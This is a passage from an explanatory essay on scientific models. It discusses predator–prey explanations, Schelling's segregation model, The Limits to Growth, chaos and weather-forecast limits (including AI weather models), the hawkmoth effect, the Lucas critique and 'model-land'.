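Whether an explanation can leave something out depends on exactly what we want to explain. If predators fight each other, the conclusion that there will be more prey no longer follows, as the poison example showed. Adding the same fighting term of 0.2y to the predators' death rate gives a balance of 115 prey and 8 predators with fishing, and 125 prey and 10 predators without. The prey now increase when fishing stops, but the predators' share still rises, from 6.5% to 7.4%. So we can ignore fighting when explaining why the share rose, but not when explaining why there were fewer prey (if there were).

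James Woodward's account starts from questions about what would have happened otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he thinks an explanation should let us see how the result would have changed if its causes had been different. The model does this for the fish:

| Yearly fishing rate | Prey | Predators | Predators' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 9 | 23% |
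| 0.2 | 35 | 8 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 40 | 7 | 15% |

This account also handles the counterexamples to Hempel well. A taller flagpole would have had a longer shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp wouldn't make the pole taller, and pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm. On Woodward's view, a false assumption in the fish model does no harm as long as the model correctly describes how different amounts of fishing would affect the real sea. If the parameters are made up, we can hope only that the model gets the direction of the change right.

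Angela Potochnik and Collin Rice both object that a model can explain even when it directly distorts causes that make a difference. The term xy may be an example. Predation is one of the causes that matter here, but the term treats fish as if they met at random, like molecules in a gas. Many prey fish swim in shoals, so a predator may find hundreds at once or none for days.

Strevens could answer that only the direction of the effect of predation matters, and the model gets that right. This answer works for the argument about balance points but not for the argument about averages, which depends on the loss of prey being exactly proportional to the number of predators. If the loss isn't proportional, the average number of predators over a cycle generally differs from the number at the balance point. So whether Potochnik's objection applies depends on which of Volterra's two arguments we use.

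Alisa Bokulich goes further and links a model's power to explain to its being a fiction. In her best cases, physicists explain some features of atoms using orbits that electrons don't really follow. The fish example gives her view little support. The explanation would be just as good if prey fish really did have endless food, so it doesn't depend on that assumption being false. The falsehoods make the mathematics easier and the cause easier to see, which helps people find and understand the explanation, but that seems different from making it correct.

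### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

Whether Volterra's explanation is right also depends on what happened in the Adriatic. A how-possibly explanation shows that certain causes could have produced a result, and a how-actually explanation shows that they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Axel Gelfert counts the Lotka–Volterra model among the exploratory models, which can suggest how-possibly explanations. (Schelling's well-known model of segregated neighbourhoods is also of this kind.)

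The market records could have changed for other reasons. Mines may have kept the boats close to shore, where the mix of fish could be different. Hungry people may have bought sharks that fishermen used to throw back. In either case, predators' share of the catch could have risen even if their share of the fish in the sea had not. Their share of the catch fell again after the war, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the boats would also have returned to deeper water and people would have stopped buying sharks.

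To find out which explanation is right, a biologist would need data that the two explanations predict differently. If hungry customers were the whole cause, an hour's fishing at a fixed place should have brought up the same mix of fish throughout the war, whereas if Volterra was right, the share of predators should have grown. She could also open the predators' stomachs to see whether they were eating the fish that are their prey in the model.

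A model's explanation has stronger support if the model reproduces several such patterns at once. Many mechanisms can make a population go up and down, so a cycle alone is weak evidence for any of them. Far fewer would also produce the right mix of species, the right delay after the fishing stops and the right diet.

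## Illustration, exploration and other uses, and how they get confused

Many models are not meant to predict or explain anything. Epstein points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already running a model, only with its assumptions hidden. Writing the model down lets other people change an assumption and see what happens. He lists sixteen reasons for doing this besides prediction. He gives them in no particular order, but they fall roughly into four groups:

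- Understanding a subject: explain it, illuminate its core dynamics, suggest analogies with other systems, discover new questions, and reveal that something apparently simple is complex (or the reverse).
- Working with theory and evidence: guide data collection, test how robust a prevailing theory is by perturbing it, and show that prevailing wisdom doesn't fit the data.
- Making decisions: narrow outcomes to a plausible range, illuminate the main uncertainties, show trade-offs, offer options during a crisis, and discipline the debate about policy.
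- Teaching: train practitioners, educate the public, and promote a scientific habit of mind.

Models can guide data collection, although we tend to think of data as coming first. Epstein's example is Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Physicists looked for radio waves only after its equations implied that they exist.

Readers can't tell from the list how to judge a particular model. A model that works well for training students may be far too simple to use in an emergency. Researchers who simulate societies have proposed a shorter list of seven purposes, which is more useful for judging models because each purpose involves different claims and different ways to check them.

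| Use | What the modeller claims about the world | How to check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Data not yet known will turn out a certain way | Compare the output with such data, several times |
| Explanation | These mechanisms could have produced the known data | See whether the mechanisms are plausible and whether the fit survives small changes |
| Description | This particular case has these features | Trace each part of the model to its evidence |
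| Theoretical exploration | Nothing, only that certain assumptions have certain consequences | Look for errors in the code, vary the assumptions and try to refute the result |
| Illustration | At most, that something is possible | See whether the example shows the idea clearly |
| Analogy | Nothing definite | See whether it leads to ideas that can be tested in some other way |
| Social learning | Nothing directly, since the model expresses how a group sees its situation | Find out whether the people involved understand each other better |

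### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is probably the best-known illustration in the social sciences. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) examines what happens when people choose where to live partly by the colour of their neighbours. Schelling scattered two kinds of counters, representing black and white residents, at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A resident's neighbours are whoever occupies the eight surrounding squares.

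Each resident wants at least a certain share of his neighbours to be of his own colour. If too few are, he moves to the nearest empty square where enough are. This continues until nobody wants to move.

One move can set off several others. Suppose everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be like themselves. A white resident with two white and three black neighbours has only 40%, so he leaves. One of his white neighbours had two white and two black neighbours. She now has one white neighbour out of three, so she wants to leave too. Where he moves in, a black resident who had two black and two white neighbours now has two black neighbours out of five, so he also wants to leave.

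In Schelling's first example with these rules, 43 of the 138 residents were discontented at the start, and on average about half of a resident's neighbours were of his own colour. When the moving stopped, that average was about 80%, and the number of residents with no neighbours of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the same counters in a different order, the average share of same-colour neighbours was about 90%.

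People could have got what they wanted with less separation. If black and white residents alternated like the colours of a chessboard, everyone away from the edge would have four neighbours of each colour and be content. But residents who move one at a time, each looking only at his own surroundings, don't reach this arrangement.

A preference for about 30% like neighbours produces sharp segregation in some set-ups of Schelling's model but not in others, although popular accounts often say that it is enough. With two groups of equal size, Schelling called the result "slight" when residents demanded about a third like neighbours and "striking" when they demanded half. There were fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one in the first case, and four or more in the second. But when one group was half the size of the other, a demand of about a third raised the smaller group's share of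 like neighbours from about 33% to 67%.

Segregation can arise even if residents don't mind the other colour. In another version, each resident wanted three neighbours of his own colour and didn't care who lived on the other five squares. About 75% of neighbours still ended up being the same colour.

The model refutes the claim that sharp segregation must come from strong prejudice. Because one counterexample is enough to refute that claim, Schelling didn't need data from any real city. The model also shows that we usually can't infer people's motives from the pattern they produce together, which Schelling (1969) named as one of his subjects in *Models of Segregation*, an earlier version of the work.

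Hegselmann (2017) recounts in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* that the psychologist James Sakoda had invented a similar board in the 1940s. In one of Sakoda's runs, people disliked the other group and were neutral about their own. In another, they had a different set of attitudes that Sakoda called "segregation". Both runs ended with about the same clusters.

The model does not show why a real city such as Chicago was segregated. Schelling deliberately left out organized discrimination and the sorting of rich from poor, and he wrote that individual choice might rank only third, behind them. In Chicago, many property deeds contained covenants that barred black buyers, and American courts enforced such covenants until 1948. According to *The Schelling Model* (2012), a page of reading notes, the model is extremely beautiful but has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in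 America. That may not hold for every neighbourhood and decade, but finding out how much mild preferences contributed would require studying deeds, loans and surveys of residents.

### Can an imaginary city tell us about a real one?

*Credible Worlds* (Sugden 2000) argues that Schelling was doing more than refuting a claim. In a 1978 version of the work, Schelling also discussed real people, such as baseball players who don't mind a mixed cafeteria table but would feel awkward as the seventh man at a table with six players of the other colour. Discussing real people would be irrelevant if he wanted only a counterexample, because a counterexample doesn't have to be realistic.

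Sugden views the checkerboard as an imaginary city that could have been real, and thinks we can reason from it to real cities much as we reason from one real city to another. If we know that Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit are segregated, we expect Cleveland to be segregated too. Sugden asks whether Cleveland's geography is any more like Baltimore's than like the checkerboard's. We can see that mild preferences cause segregation in the imaginary city, so when we find the same pattern in a real city, it becomes credible that they cause it there too.

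The imaginary city has to be credible for this to work. The assumptions behind it should be consistent with each other and with what we know about causes in the real world. Sugden compares this to a realistic novel, in which the events never happened but nobody acts out of character. Sugden's *How fictional accounts can explain* defends this view against Julian Reiss, who had argued that only true accounts can explain.

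Reasoning from Baltimore, however, differs in an important way from reasoning from the board. Baltimore and Cleveland had the same federal lending rules and similar property laws, so whatever segregated one probably affected the other, even if we don't know what it was. The board shares with Cleveland only what Schelling put on it. Preferences must be the cause of segregation on the board because he allowed no other, whereas segregation in Cleveland had several possible causes.

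Sugden is probably right that the model does more than a bare counterexample. Most people find it believable that others dislike being heavily outnumbered, so the model gives researchers a good reason to look for this preference in a real city. They can't learn from it how much of the city's segregation the preference produced. Schelling found that segregation on the board rises rapidly as the demand goes from about 35% to 50%, so Sugden's inference that the amount of segregation doesn't depend on how strong the preferences are is wrong even there.

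In a later paper, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden still defends his account but accepts that many modellers see their own work as "conceptual exploration", meaning the study of a model's internal properties without asking how it relates to the real world.

### Exploration, description, analogy and social learning

Schelling moved his counters by hand and warned that he had too few examples to generalize from. Other researchers later simulated dozens of variants, though American Scientist (2013) reports that mathematicians had found it hard to prove much about the model. Systematic work of this kind is theoretical exploration. Another example is the study of models of how opinions spread. In a simple one, everybody has an opinion between 0 and 1, and people meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than a fixed threshold, both move to the midpoint. With a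 threshold of 0.25, people at 0.3 and 0.5 both move to 0.4, but people at 0.3 and 0.7 ignore each other. A threshold of 0.5 typically leads to one shared opinion, and a threshold of 0.2 to two camps. In 2002, Guillaume Deffuant and colleagues added a few extremists to a more elaborate version and ran it many times with different parameters. They mapped the conditions under which the population settled in the middle, split between the two extremes or drifted to one of them. These results show what follows from the model's assumptions, and they may suggest a hypothesis about real voters, but they aren't evidence for it.

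A descriptive model records what someone has observed in one case or a few similar ones. In 1998, Scott Moss published a simulation of how staff at a British water company deal with crises at a pumping station, based on long discussions with people at the company. Words or pictures might have been enough to describe a station where nothing changes, but a simulation can also show how several people and machines affect each other over time. Moss acknowledged that he had to borrow existing theories of how people solve problems, and he concluded only that the company's procedures for severe crises needed investigation. Even a very detailed description like this may give us no information about other pumping stations.

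Robert Axelrod's tournaments are a well-known example of analogy. Around 1980, he invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a game against each other repeatedly. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Over 200 rounds, it loses narrowly to a program that always defects, by 199 points to 204, but two players using tit for tat get 600 each. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod used this to think about the First World War, when soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire as long as the other side did. The comparison is illuminating, but nobody had measured the soldiers' payoffs. A "move" also means something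 different for soldiers than it does for bacteria, which Axelrod also discussed. This flexibility makes an analogy useful for finding ideas but hard to use for testing them. Epstein similarly suggests that revolutions might spread like epidemics. Researchers could then borrow the theory of infectious disease, but they would first have to find out whether revolutions do spread that way.

Models for social learning help people with different interests understand each other. In Nan Province in northern Thailand, government agencies wanted to restore forest on land where villagers grazed cattle. Researchers worked with herders, foresters and rangers to build a simulation of how the vegetation changes and how the cattle use it. Some of the other participants had at first refused to meet the herders. The herders asked the researchers to change the model so that they could try out new methods, such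 as rotating cattle between pastures of ruzi grass. Trust improved, and the two sides designed a joint field experiment on sown pasture. The model's success as a means of communication doesn't show that it would have predicted the growth of the grass correctly. A particular risk of this use is that the most powerful participants will get their own view of the problem built into the model.

### How one use gets mistaken for another

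The same equations or code can serve several purposes, but they don't show which of those purposes they have been tested for. Phrases like "a predictive model" add to the confusion because they suggest that prediction is a property of the code rather than a use of it.

People who work on a model for a long time can start to see it in everything they study. For example, an ecologist who has studied the Lotka–Volterra equations for years may see a cycle in animal counts and conclude that predators are causing it. She is then using a model she explored theoretically as an explanation, without ruling out other causes.

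A detailed description can also be mistaken for an explanation. Moss's simulation could produce the same outcome as a real crisis without explaining it, because so many of its parts match the real station that nobody can tell which of them matter. Finding out would require removing parts one at a time or comparing other stations.

Readers can mistake an illustration for a general result. In Schelling's example, two equal groups segregate sharply when everyone demands that at least half of their neighbors be from their own group, but it would be wrong to infer that equal groups also segregate sharply when everyone demands only a third. An explanation can also look like a prediction because its author has adjusted it to fit the data it explains.

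A model built for one purpose can be properly adapted to another. Farmers in the Cévennes National Park in France played a role-playing game, based on a simulation, about pine trees spreading into their pastures. They later asked to use the simulation to plan how to manage their land. It had not been designed for this, so the researchers built a new version that showed the land in finer detail. Models often develop from illustrations into explanations and then into tools for prediction, but each step usually requires new tests and substantial rebuilding.

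### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a famous case of an illustration that people read as a prediction. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, scientists and officials. They used a computer model called World3, which simulates the world as a single region from 1900 to 2100. The model's main parts are population, industry, food, non-renewable resources and pollution.

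The parts affect each other through feedback, often with long delays. Factories produce the equipment for more factories, so industry grows exponentially. As resources run down, extracting what is left takes more equipment, which leaves less for new factories. Pollution does much of its harm years after it is released.

In the "standard run", which assumes no major changes in how the world works, industrial output peaks early in the twenty-first century. Population keeps growing for some time after that, then falls steeply. Doubling the resources lets industry grow for longer, but then pollution causes the collapse. In some other runs, early limits on births and investment lead to a stable world.

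The book also explains why large reserves don't last long when use keeps growing. If a supply would last S years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a yearly rate r, it will last only

T = ln(1 + rS)/r

years. The book's figures for oil were 31 years of known reserves and growth of 3.9% a year, which gives about 20 years. With five times as much oil, the answer is only 50 years, although at a constant rate of use it would be 155.

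*The Limits to Growth* described its graphs as predictions only "in the most limited sense of the word", and said the graphs showed the system's tendencies rather than exact values for particular years. It left off the vertical scales for this reason.

Many readers took the book as a forecast anyway. Critics later said it had predicted that oil would run out by 1992, a date that comes from adding the 20 years for known reserves to 1972. Economists objected that World3 had no prices. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and have a reason to look for substitutes. This is a serious objection to World3 as a forecast. It matters less for an illustration of how growth and delays can lead to collapse, although readers still need to know that the model leaves out something that could prevent collapse.

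The authors were partly responsible for this reading. Early in the book, they wrote that if growth trends continued unchanged, the "most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. An illustration can show that a collapse is possible, but not that it is probable. They also said the model was already developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers, but didn't make clear how. And they often wrote about the model's variables as if they were the real population and the real environment.

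In 2008, Graham Turner compared World3's runs with data from 1970 to 2000. The data matched the standard run fairly well, and better than they matched a run with rapid technological progress or one with a stabilized world. In 2021, Gaya Herrington used newer data and found the closest matches with the doubled-resources run, which ends in collapse, and the technology run, which ends in a much milder decline.

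These comparisons count against the claim that events quickly proved the book wrong, but they are weak evidence that a collapse is coming. The runs differ fairly little before about 2020, so we can't tell from earlier data which one the world is following. Extending the trends of 1970 would also have given many of the figures roughly right, without predicting a collapse.

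## Why a good model can still predict badly

The makers of World3 said that their graphs didn't give exact values for particular years. Other modellers do want exact values, but their models can get them badly wrong even when the equations are right or very nearly right. The user may start the model from slightly wrong values, its parameters may be off, or its equations may have slightly the wrong form. The system being modelled may also change after the modeller has finished. Better measurements and faster computers help with some of these problems much more than with others.

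### Starting values

Suppose the fish in a pond breed once a week. Let x be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold, and suppose it changes from week to week by the rule

x → 4x(1 − x)

When the pond is nearly empty, 1 − x is close to 1 and the number of fish almost quadruples. When it is nearly full, the fish crowd each other out and the next generation is tiny. If x is 0.3 this week, it will be 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 next week. Nothing in the model is random, so anyone who knew x exactly could calculate it for any later week.

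Now suppose the true value is 0.300 and a biologist measures 0.301:

| Week | True value | Biologist's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By week 10 the pond is almost empty, but she expects it to be well over half full.

Each week, the rule multiplies a small error by about 4 − 8x (ignoring the sign). This factor is 1.6 when x is 0.3 but only 0.3 when x is 0.54, so the error sometimes shrinks. Over many weeks, however, the error doubles each week on average. An error of one in a million reaches 0.1 in about 17 weeks, since 17 doublings multiply it by about 131,000. Measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by only ten weeks, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

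For systems in general, a small starting error δ₀ grows to about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

after a time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, which is the long-run average of the logarithm of the growth factor. For the pond it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per week. If a is the largest error the user can accept, the forecast is good for a time of roughly

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(a/δ₀)

Improving the accuracy of the measurement helps so little because the accuracy appears only inside the logarithm. A system that stays within bounds but has a positive λ is, roughly speaking, chaotic. The Lotka–Volterra model of rabbits and foxes is not chaotic: if we start it with 41 rabbits instead of 40, we get a slightly different cycle, and the two forecasts drift apart only gradually.

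Forecasters deal with chaos by giving probabilities. They run the model many times from starting values that all fit the measurements, and count how often each outcome occurs. If the pond is less than a tenth full in week 8 in 300 of 1,000 runs, the forecasters put the chance of that at 30%. Forecasts for later weeks are vaguer, and for the pond the probability eventually settles at about 20%, whatever the biologist measured. But if the equation is right and the starting values are a fair sample of the possibilities, the forecasts aren't misleading.

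### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

In the pond, a better measurement always extends the forecast a little. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that better measurements may help less in the atmosphere, because small errors there grow faster than large ones. An error about a single thundercloud can double in about an hour, while an error about a large storm system may take a day or more. Each improvement in measurement then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the second two, the third one and so on, the total gain could never exceed eight days.

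In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used detailed global weather models to estimate how far ahead day-to-day weather outside the tropics can be usefully forecast. They put the limit at about 10 days, and found that reducing the errors in the starting values tenfold would extend it by up to 5 days. The extended range agrees with the traditional estimate of about two weeks.

AI weather models have improved forecasts but have not clearly moved this limit. These models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put one into daily operation alongside its physical model in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures. The American agency NOAA followed in December 2025 and said its set of AI forecasts stayed useful 18 to 24 hours longer than its conventional set.

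In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim searched for the starting values that would have given GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, its best forecasts for 2020. These values cut the ten-day error by 86% on average, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days. However, the researchers needed to know the later weather to find these values, so they weren't predicting it. When they put the same values into Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, which suggests that many of the changes to the starting values were making up for GraphCast's own faults.

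Such models may also be unable to reveal the limit. Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that tiny errors in the starting conditions don't grow nearly as fast in Pangu-Weather as physics implies. Taken literally, this would mean that the weather is predictable indefinitely. With errors as large as those in today's measurements, the model behaved much more like the physical models, so it can still be good for ordinary forecasting.

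### Parameters

Some errors in parameters also grow over time. If an ecologist sets the growth rate of rabbits on an island without foxes at 1.05 when it is really 1, her forecast after ten years will be about 65% too high, since e^(0.05 × 10) = 1.65. If she sets the foxes' death rate at 0.55 when it is really 0.5, the model's balance point will be 27.5 rabbits instead of 25, but this error won't grow. In a chaotic system, a wrong parameter adds a small new error at every step, and these errors grow. Using 3.99 in place of 4 in the pond equation changes next week's number by at most 0.0025, but that error then doubles like the others. Counting the fish again corrects the starting value, but the wrong parameter immediately starts adding errors to the new forecast.

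Large models have many parameters, and the errors in those parameters accumulate. *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a guide for teachers of the subject, calls this the "uncertainty cascade". If a result is the product of ten numbers, each uncertain by about 10%, and their errors are independent, the result is uncertain by about √10 × 10%, or 32%. If all ten numbers are 10% too high, the result is about 2.6 times the true value. Adding realistic detail to a model may therefore make its forecasts worse. For much the same reason, a false but simple model of wheat yields can predict better than the true one when data are scarce.

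Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. It can show the ecologist which parameter most needs measuring. But varying only the numbers can't show her what would happen if the equation itself had the wrong form.

### A pond with nearly the right equation

Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, use the pond to show how much damage a small structural error can do. The demon comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intelligence that knew every law of nature and the state of everything, and could therefore calculate the entire future. Frigg and colleagues give the demon two apprentices, who can both calculate without limit. The senior apprentice knows the true equation but can't measure the number of fish exactly. The freshman can't measure it exactly either, and he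 believes that the equation is x → 4x(1 − x), when it is really

x → (1 − ε) × 4x(1 − x) + ε × (16/5)x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. In any one week, his equation is wrong by at most 0.005. This happens when x is about 0.853, where he gets 0.500 and the true answer is 0.495. On a graph, the two curves are hard to tell apart. The freshman can't fix the error by replacing his 4 with a better number, because no number turns one equation into the other.

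The freshman's forecast would go wrong even with a perfect measurement. If we start both equations at exactly 0.3, the true value in week 2 is 0.540 and the freshman's is 0.538, but by week 10 the true value is about 0.35 and the freshman's is 0.04.

This is not surprising, since a new error enters each week and then doubles. The more important result is that the two apprentices' probabilities diverged. Frigg and colleagues started both equations from the same 1,024 values, all consistent with one rough measurement. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into 32 equal bins and used the share of runs in each bin as its probability. The two sets of probabilities were similar in weeks 2 and 4, but by week 8 they hardly overlapped, and the freshman gave a high probability to outcomes that didn't happen and almost none to those that did.

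To check that this wasn't bad luck, they repeated the calculation with 2,048 different sets of starting values. They measured the gap between the two forecasts by the relative entropy,

S = Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is the freshman's probability for a bin, q is the senior apprentice's, and we add up the results for all the bins. It is 0 if the forecasts are identical and could reach about 10.4 in this set-up. The forecasts in the first example scored 8.2. In week 8, almost half of the 2,048 pairs scored 7 or more, and the freshman's probabilities were in line with the senior apprentice's in only about a quarter of the cases.

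The freshman then opens a casino, where gamblers bet on which bin the pond will be in four weeks later. His probabilities still look good that far ahead. He pays 1/p for each pound bet on an outcome with probability p, so a successful £1 bet at 25% returns £4. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each. In every round, the first bets a tenth of his money on outcomes the freshman gives a probability above 1/2, the second on those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down. None of them knows anything that the freshman doesn't. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least ten times what they brought and two are broke. When Frigg and colleagues gave 2,048 such casinos £1 million each, most failed within a few rounds and none lasted much beyond 40.

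The freshman loses more by underestimating a probability than he gains by overestimating one, so his mistakes don't cancel out. Suppose he sets odds for a 1% chance when the true chance is 10%. He pays out £100 one time in ten, so he loses an average of £9 for each £1 bet. If he sets odds for a 10% chance when the true chance is 1%, he gains an average of only 90p.

He can protect himself by shortening his odds. If he never treats an outcome as less than 20% likely, he never pays more than £5 on a £1 bet, and none of the gamblers gets rich. With a minimum of 5%, two of them still do. But with the 20% minimum, he may have to give 95% to an outcome and 20% to its opposite. These add up to more than 100%, so they aren't probabilities, and Frigg and colleagues leave open how someone should make decisions with them.

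The casino also loses so badly because its owner never learns from his losses. A real bookmaker who kept losing on outcomes he had called unlikely would change his odds, just as weather forecasters correct their models for past errors. Such corrections help only if the same kind of forecast is made repeatedly.

### The dispute over the hawkmoth effect

Erica Thompson named this sensitivity to a model's structure the "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to starting values. Nobody disputes the calculations for the pond, but researchers disagree about how many useful models behave the same way.

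Frigg and colleagues try to generalize using the idea of structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations leaves the overall pattern of its behaviour the same. The Lotka–Volterra model isn't, because a tiny limit on the grass makes its endless cycles die out. Stability is typical of systems described by two variables, but the mathematician Stephen Smale showed in 1966 that this isn't true of systems with more variables, some of which can't even be approximated by stable ones. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model, in which effects aren't simply proportional to their causes, should have to argue that it is stable. They acknowledge that the last step of their argument, from instability to bad probabilities, is plausible but not proved.

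Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, read the argument as an attack on climate modelling and reject it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this paper contains some of Eric Winsberg's reasons for thinking that most climate science is also "immune" to worries about the butterfly effect. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2016, online 2022), by the same two philosophers, describes the case against climate models as an argument by analogy with the pond and looks for differences that weaken the analogy. One difference that seems important is the kind of question people ask, since the average temperature of a decade is a very different kind of quantity from the number of fish in week 8.

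Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg continued the criticism in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), but they accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes destroy forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does. Forecasts of Hurricane Sandy in 2012 are an example. About a week before the storm hit New Jersey, the main European model predicted that it would turn towards the American coast, while the main American model predicted that it would head out to sea. A later study traced much of the difference to how the two models represented thunderclouds, not to their starting values.

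Their main objection is that structural instability has no equivalent of the Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast errors grow in a chaotic system. A forecaster can use that rate to work out how long her predictions will stay reliable. Structural instability means only that the overall pattern of behaviour changes, and the change may be too slow or too small to matter. With plenty of grass, for example, the cycles of rabbits and foxes die out so slowly that a five-year forecast can ignore the change.

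Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, finds that the two sides agree on more than their language suggests, since both accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases. He grants that we can't infer from instability how large the errors will be or when they will appear, and that whole classes of climate models can be stable under Smale's theorem. But he argues that a difference in the overall pattern can still ruin a forecast, and that not knowing when this will happen is a reason to investigate. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms by Winsberg and his co-authors fail.

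Like Schelling's board, the pond is best understood as an illustration. It is a counterexample to the claim that a nearly correct equation always gives nearly correct probabilities, but it can't show how common the problem is. The mathematics hasn't settled this either, because the theorems cover far more systems than anyone uses as a climate model. Whether the forecaster should bear the burden of proof seems to depend on what she is forecasting. If she makes the same kind of forecast every day, she can point to her record, but if she is forecasting conditions in 2080, she has no record of similar forecasts to point to.

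### When the target changes

Even a model with no errors can fail if its target changes. This can happen when the target is human behavior, because people, unlike the weather, respond to forecasts and to the policies that governments base on models.

The economist Robert Lucas made the best-known version of this point in 1976. His argument is easiest to follow with the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. It is named after the Phillips of the hydraulic economy, who found in 1958 that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Suppose that unemployment u really depends on how far inflation π exceeds the inflation e that people expect:

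u = 5 − 0.5(π − e)

with everything in percent. Higher prices tempt firms to hire, but only if wages haven't already risen to match. For years, people have expected inflation of 2%, so an economist who fits a line to the data finds

u = 6 − 0.5π

This line fits perfectly, and according to it, raising inflation to 6% should cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. That may work for a year, while people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, the term in brackets returns to zero and unemployment goes back to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%. The 6 in the economist's line was 5 + 0.5 × 2, where the 2 was the inflation people expected. Under the new policy they expect 6%, so it becomes 5 + 0.5 × 6, or 8.

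According to the Lucas critique, parameters that are stable under one policy may change under another, so a good fit to past data doesn't show what a new policy would do. In 1975 the United States had about 9% inflation and 8.5% unemployment, a combination inconsistent with the old Phillips curve relating the two. The jump in oil prices also contributed, so those years weren't a clean test of Lucas's explanation.

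Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that don't change with policy, such as people's tastes and firms' technology. This avoids the problem only if policy doesn't affect them. The critique is also weaker for small, routine policy changes, which may not affect expectations. The economist's line could have kept forecasting unemployment well as long as nobody tried to exploit it.

A published forecast can change the events it predicts, even if policy stays the same. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* (2025) describes how forecasts of political violence can do this. Rebels may avoid the places where the government expects them. A state that expects unrest may use more force, and aid agencies may draw attention or resentment to the places they single out. The paper suggests that simple models that project past violence forward may be less affected, partly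 because they don't depend on information that people can manipulate.

Suppose a town has an 80% chance of an attack next month if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast brings enough patrols to lower the chance by 0.6 points. Writing both as fractions, a forecast of p makes the true chance

0.8 − 0.6p

If an analyst publishes a forecast of 0.8, the true chance falls to 0.32. Her forecast will look much too high, although it was correct until she published it, and publishing it may have saved lives. If she publishes 0.5, the true chance will be 0.5. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever people's reaction changes with the forecast without sudden jumps.

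The analyst can use this result only if she has a second model that predicts how people will react. The rebels may also work out what she is doing. The most accurate number to publish is 0.5, but the town would be safer if she published 0.8.

### Model-land

In *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), Thompson and Leonard Smith use "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are all true. Inside it, an analyst can calculate the best decision or the exact chance of a disaster. Thompson and Smith argue that these results are not statements about the real world until someone gives a reason to think they carry over.

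Imagine that engineers simulate a river 1,000 times and it overflows a planned flood wall in 10 of the runs. The 1% is a fact about the runs. Running the simulation a million times would make it more precise but wouldn't bring it any closer to the river. To get a probability for the river, the engineers have to allow for the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Suppose they put that chance at 10%, and think that in that case the wall would have a 20% chance of failing. The overall probability is then

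0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029

or about 3%. This is nearly three times the simulated figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

In August 2007, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said that markets were making "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If market moves followed a bell curve, one that large should happen about once in 10^137 days, so it is far more likely that they did not follow one.

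Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. The first is for questions that keep coming up, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The forecaster can compare the model's probabilities with what happened on many earlier occasions that weren't used to build the model, and correct them. The second is for questions that go beyond the conditions in past data, such as what the climate will be in 2080. Experts then have to judge how far to trust the model and state that judgment openly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did this in 2013. 90% of its models' results for future global temperatures fell within a certain range, but the panel called this range only "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%.

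The second way is clearly weaker, because experts can also be wrong and often learned what they know from the same models. Lam thinks structural error strengthens the case for including expert judgement systematically, but says how to do so is still an open question. Averaging over many models doesn't remove the need for expert judgement. Frigg and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the possible models of a target or give each one a non-arbitrary probability, and that the true model may not be among those anyone has thought of.

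The engineers' figures of 10% and 20% are therefore guesses. Using them is still better than leaving out the possibility that the model is seriously wrong, which amounts to guessing that its probability is zero.

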